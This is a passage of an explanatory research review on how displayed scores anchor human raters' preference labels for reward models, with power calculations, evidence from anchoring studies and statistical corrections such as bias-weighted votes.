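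A blind panel of people who have seen neither the numbers nor the scoring rules would help. They watch complete episodes from the trained agents, without knowing which labels trained which agent, and choose the better agent. If the true-return agent scores higher on the hidden reward and the panel prefers it, the display probably gave raters useful information. If it scores higher on the hidden reward but the panel prefers the other agent, the raters may have replaced their own standard with the displayed numbers.

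Raters can also judge some of their pairs again a week later, without seeing the numbers. If the numbers' effect on their choices has disappeared, it probably didn't come from useful information. An effect that remains is harder to interpret, because raters may have worked out the scoring rules from the returns or may remember their answers. Raters should choose again instead of confirming their earlier choices, because people in Wu's experiment rarely objected when the screen showed the wrong choice as theirs.

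### How many raters?

When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked about "immediate outcomes", agreement with partial return rose from 54.8% to 65.2%. Suppose an experiment should have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, using the usual 5% significance threshold. If every label were independent, each group would need

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.548\times0.452+0.652\times0.348\big]}{(0.652-0.548)^2}\approx 344\text{ labels}$$

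Seven people could supply these labels at 50 each, but some people care more about immediate rewards than others, so 50 labels from one person resemble each other and carry less information than labels from 50 different people. For $m$ labels per person with a within-person correlation of $\rho$, the required number of labels is multiplied by the *design effect*, $1+(m-1)\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0.05, this is $1+49\times0.05=3.45$, and each group needs about 1,190 labels from 24 people.

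| Labels per person | Assumed correlation | Labels per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 344 | 7 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 1,190 | 24 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 2,030 | 41 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 670 | 34 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2,050 | 21 |

Doubling the labels per person from 50 to 100 reduces the number of people needed by only three. The full design would need 168 people and 8,400 labels. Detecting a difference half as large would need 98 people per group. The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, but researchers could estimate it from the preference data that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues published.

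The question experiment had nine people per group, with 434 and 437 usable labels. Comparing the two percentages as if all labels were independent gives p ≈ 0.002 (the reported value is 0.016). If labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, p rises to about 0.09, and the experiment would have had only a 40% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. Both groups judged the same pairs, which should make the comparison somewhat more precise than this calculation allows.

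Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, simulated the same problem for human ratings of computer-written summaries. All the simulated systems were equally good, so a test at the 5% threshold should have found a difference 5% of the time. Tests that ignored which annotator gave each rating found a difference about 40% of the time when three annotators did all the rating, and still did so about 8% of the time with 60 annotators.

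Steen and Markert recommend a *mixed-effects model*, which estimates the average effect and how much people and items vary around it. The logistic rule above becomes a mixed-effects model if the $v_j$ and $b_i$ come from normal distributions whose spread the model estimates. For agreement with a target, the model needs a baseline for each rater and another for each pair, and *Who and What?* (2026) describes such baselines as good practice even for less subjective labelling tasks. A simpler alternative is to calculate one agreement rate per person and compare the 24 rates in one group with the 24 in another.

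Small studies are also common in language-processing research. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) estimates that a typical evaluation, in which three workers rate each of 100 items, can reliably detect only differences of at least about a fifth of the rating scale.

### Hiding the number or showing it later

The surest way to stop a displayed return from influencing raters is to remove it. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements of the same prints after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* sets out a procedure to prevent this, in which forensic experts see only what is relevant to their task and start with the evidence. If raters of an agent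 followed this procedure, they would watch the clips first and never see the return.

Changing how a predicted rating is displayed helps less. Adomavicius et al. (2019) tested seven formats in *Reducing Recommender System Biases*. Inflated and deflated predictions moved people's ratings 0.80 points apart when shown as a precise number and about 0.49 points apart when shown as a graphic, but no format removed the bias. Bonuses may not help, since offering them to the best annotators made no meaningful difference in *Bias in the Loop*.

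If raters need extra information, they could label first and see it afterwards. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI's confidence in each finding from the start, with a red flag marking any finding at 60% or more. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis before they saw the AI's output.

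| | AI shown at once | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that radiologists accepted | 71% | 65% |
| Jump in acceptance at the 60% threshold | 24 points | 11 points |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

The jump at the threshold is the best evidence of anchoring, because a flag adds almost nothing to a confidence figure already on the screen. Radiologists who diagnosed first made nearly all their decisions before they saw a flag, so much of their 11-point jump probably reflects the X-rays themselves. The 13-point gap between the groups is a better estimate of the flag's effect.

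But people rarely changed a diagnosis once they had made it, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. They revised 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and those 70 were about 5% of the ones that conflicted with the AI. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes the same trade-off in other studies, where people who decide first rely less on wrong advice but experts also make less use of good advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) treats it as an open question whether an initial estimate protects people or makes their mistakes harder to correct.

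Having raters label before they see extra information therefore suits information that shouldn't influence the label, and the reward model can train on their first answer. It doesn't suit an outcome summary that raters need. If they can't see from the video that a robot missed the object, they should learn that before they choose.

Random order and calibration items, such as Toker and colleagues' reviews, address other problems but do not reduce the influence of a number shown beside every clip.

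### Correcting the labels afterwards

Any correction depends on knowing what the rater saw. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference datasets for language models often include timestamps but don't reliably identify raters, and they usually omit what raters saw earlier, their workload and their breaks. Datasets should record the exact numbers and text on the screen, the wording of the question, the positions of the clips and the preceding pairs for each label. Recording these details takes almost no effort, and nobody can reconstruct them later.

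With that record, the reward model can account for the display during training:

$$P(A)=\mathrm{logistic}\Big(\sum_A\hat r-\sum_B\hat r+L\times\text{displayed difference}\Big)$$

The agent then trains on $\hat r$ alone, without the display's contribution. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* proposes a related correction, an algorithm that adjusts ratings after people submit them.

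This correction fails if every rater saw the true return, because $\hat r$ can absorb any part of the displayed difference, so every value of $L$ fits the votes equally well. To determine $L$, the researchers need some labels collected with the numbers hidden or shuffled. They could get these by randomly hiding the numbers on, say, a fifth of the pairs, as long as raters judge those pairs by the same standard as the rest.

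Horter and colleagues instead give less influence to votes that look biased. If $D$ is their language model's estimate of the probability that a vote is biased, the vote's multiplier in the logistic rule is

$$\beta=\mathrm{logistic}\big(k(\theta-D)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the probability at which $\beta$ falls to one half and $k$ sets how steeply it falls. With invented values of $k=10$ and $\theta=0.5$, a vote with $D=0.2$ gets a $\beta$ of 0.95 and one with $D=0.8$ gets 0.05. Suppose three votes favour a biased answer and one favours the correct answer. While the reward model still rates the answers equally, each vote's pull is proportional to its $\beta$, so the biased votes pull with $3\times0.05=0.15$ and the correct one with 0.95. Any fixed $\beta$ would leave the biased side three times as strong.

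Horter and colleagues simulated votes on questions that tend to provoke cognitive biases. Before training, the language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time.

| Biased votes for each correct vote | Correct answers, fixed $\beta$ | Correct answers, adjusted $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

On a smaller set of questions, the adjusted version answered 49.2% correctly and the fixed versions 9 to 10%. With only 21 test questions, the adjusted version's gain over the untrained model was not significant.

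The method depends heavily on how well the judge recognises each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed $\beta$. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The results also relied on 20 annotated examples per bias, which the researchers used to correct the judge's systematic mistakes, and on questions with known answers, which they used to choose $k$ and $\theta$.

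In those tests, the judge could often recognise a bias from the chosen answer. To assess a vote between two clips, it would need a record of what was displayed, and even then it could establish only that the vote agreed with the number. Many votes that agree with a true return are correct. Giving less weight to all votes that agree would favour those that contradict the return and bias the learned reward in the opposite direction.
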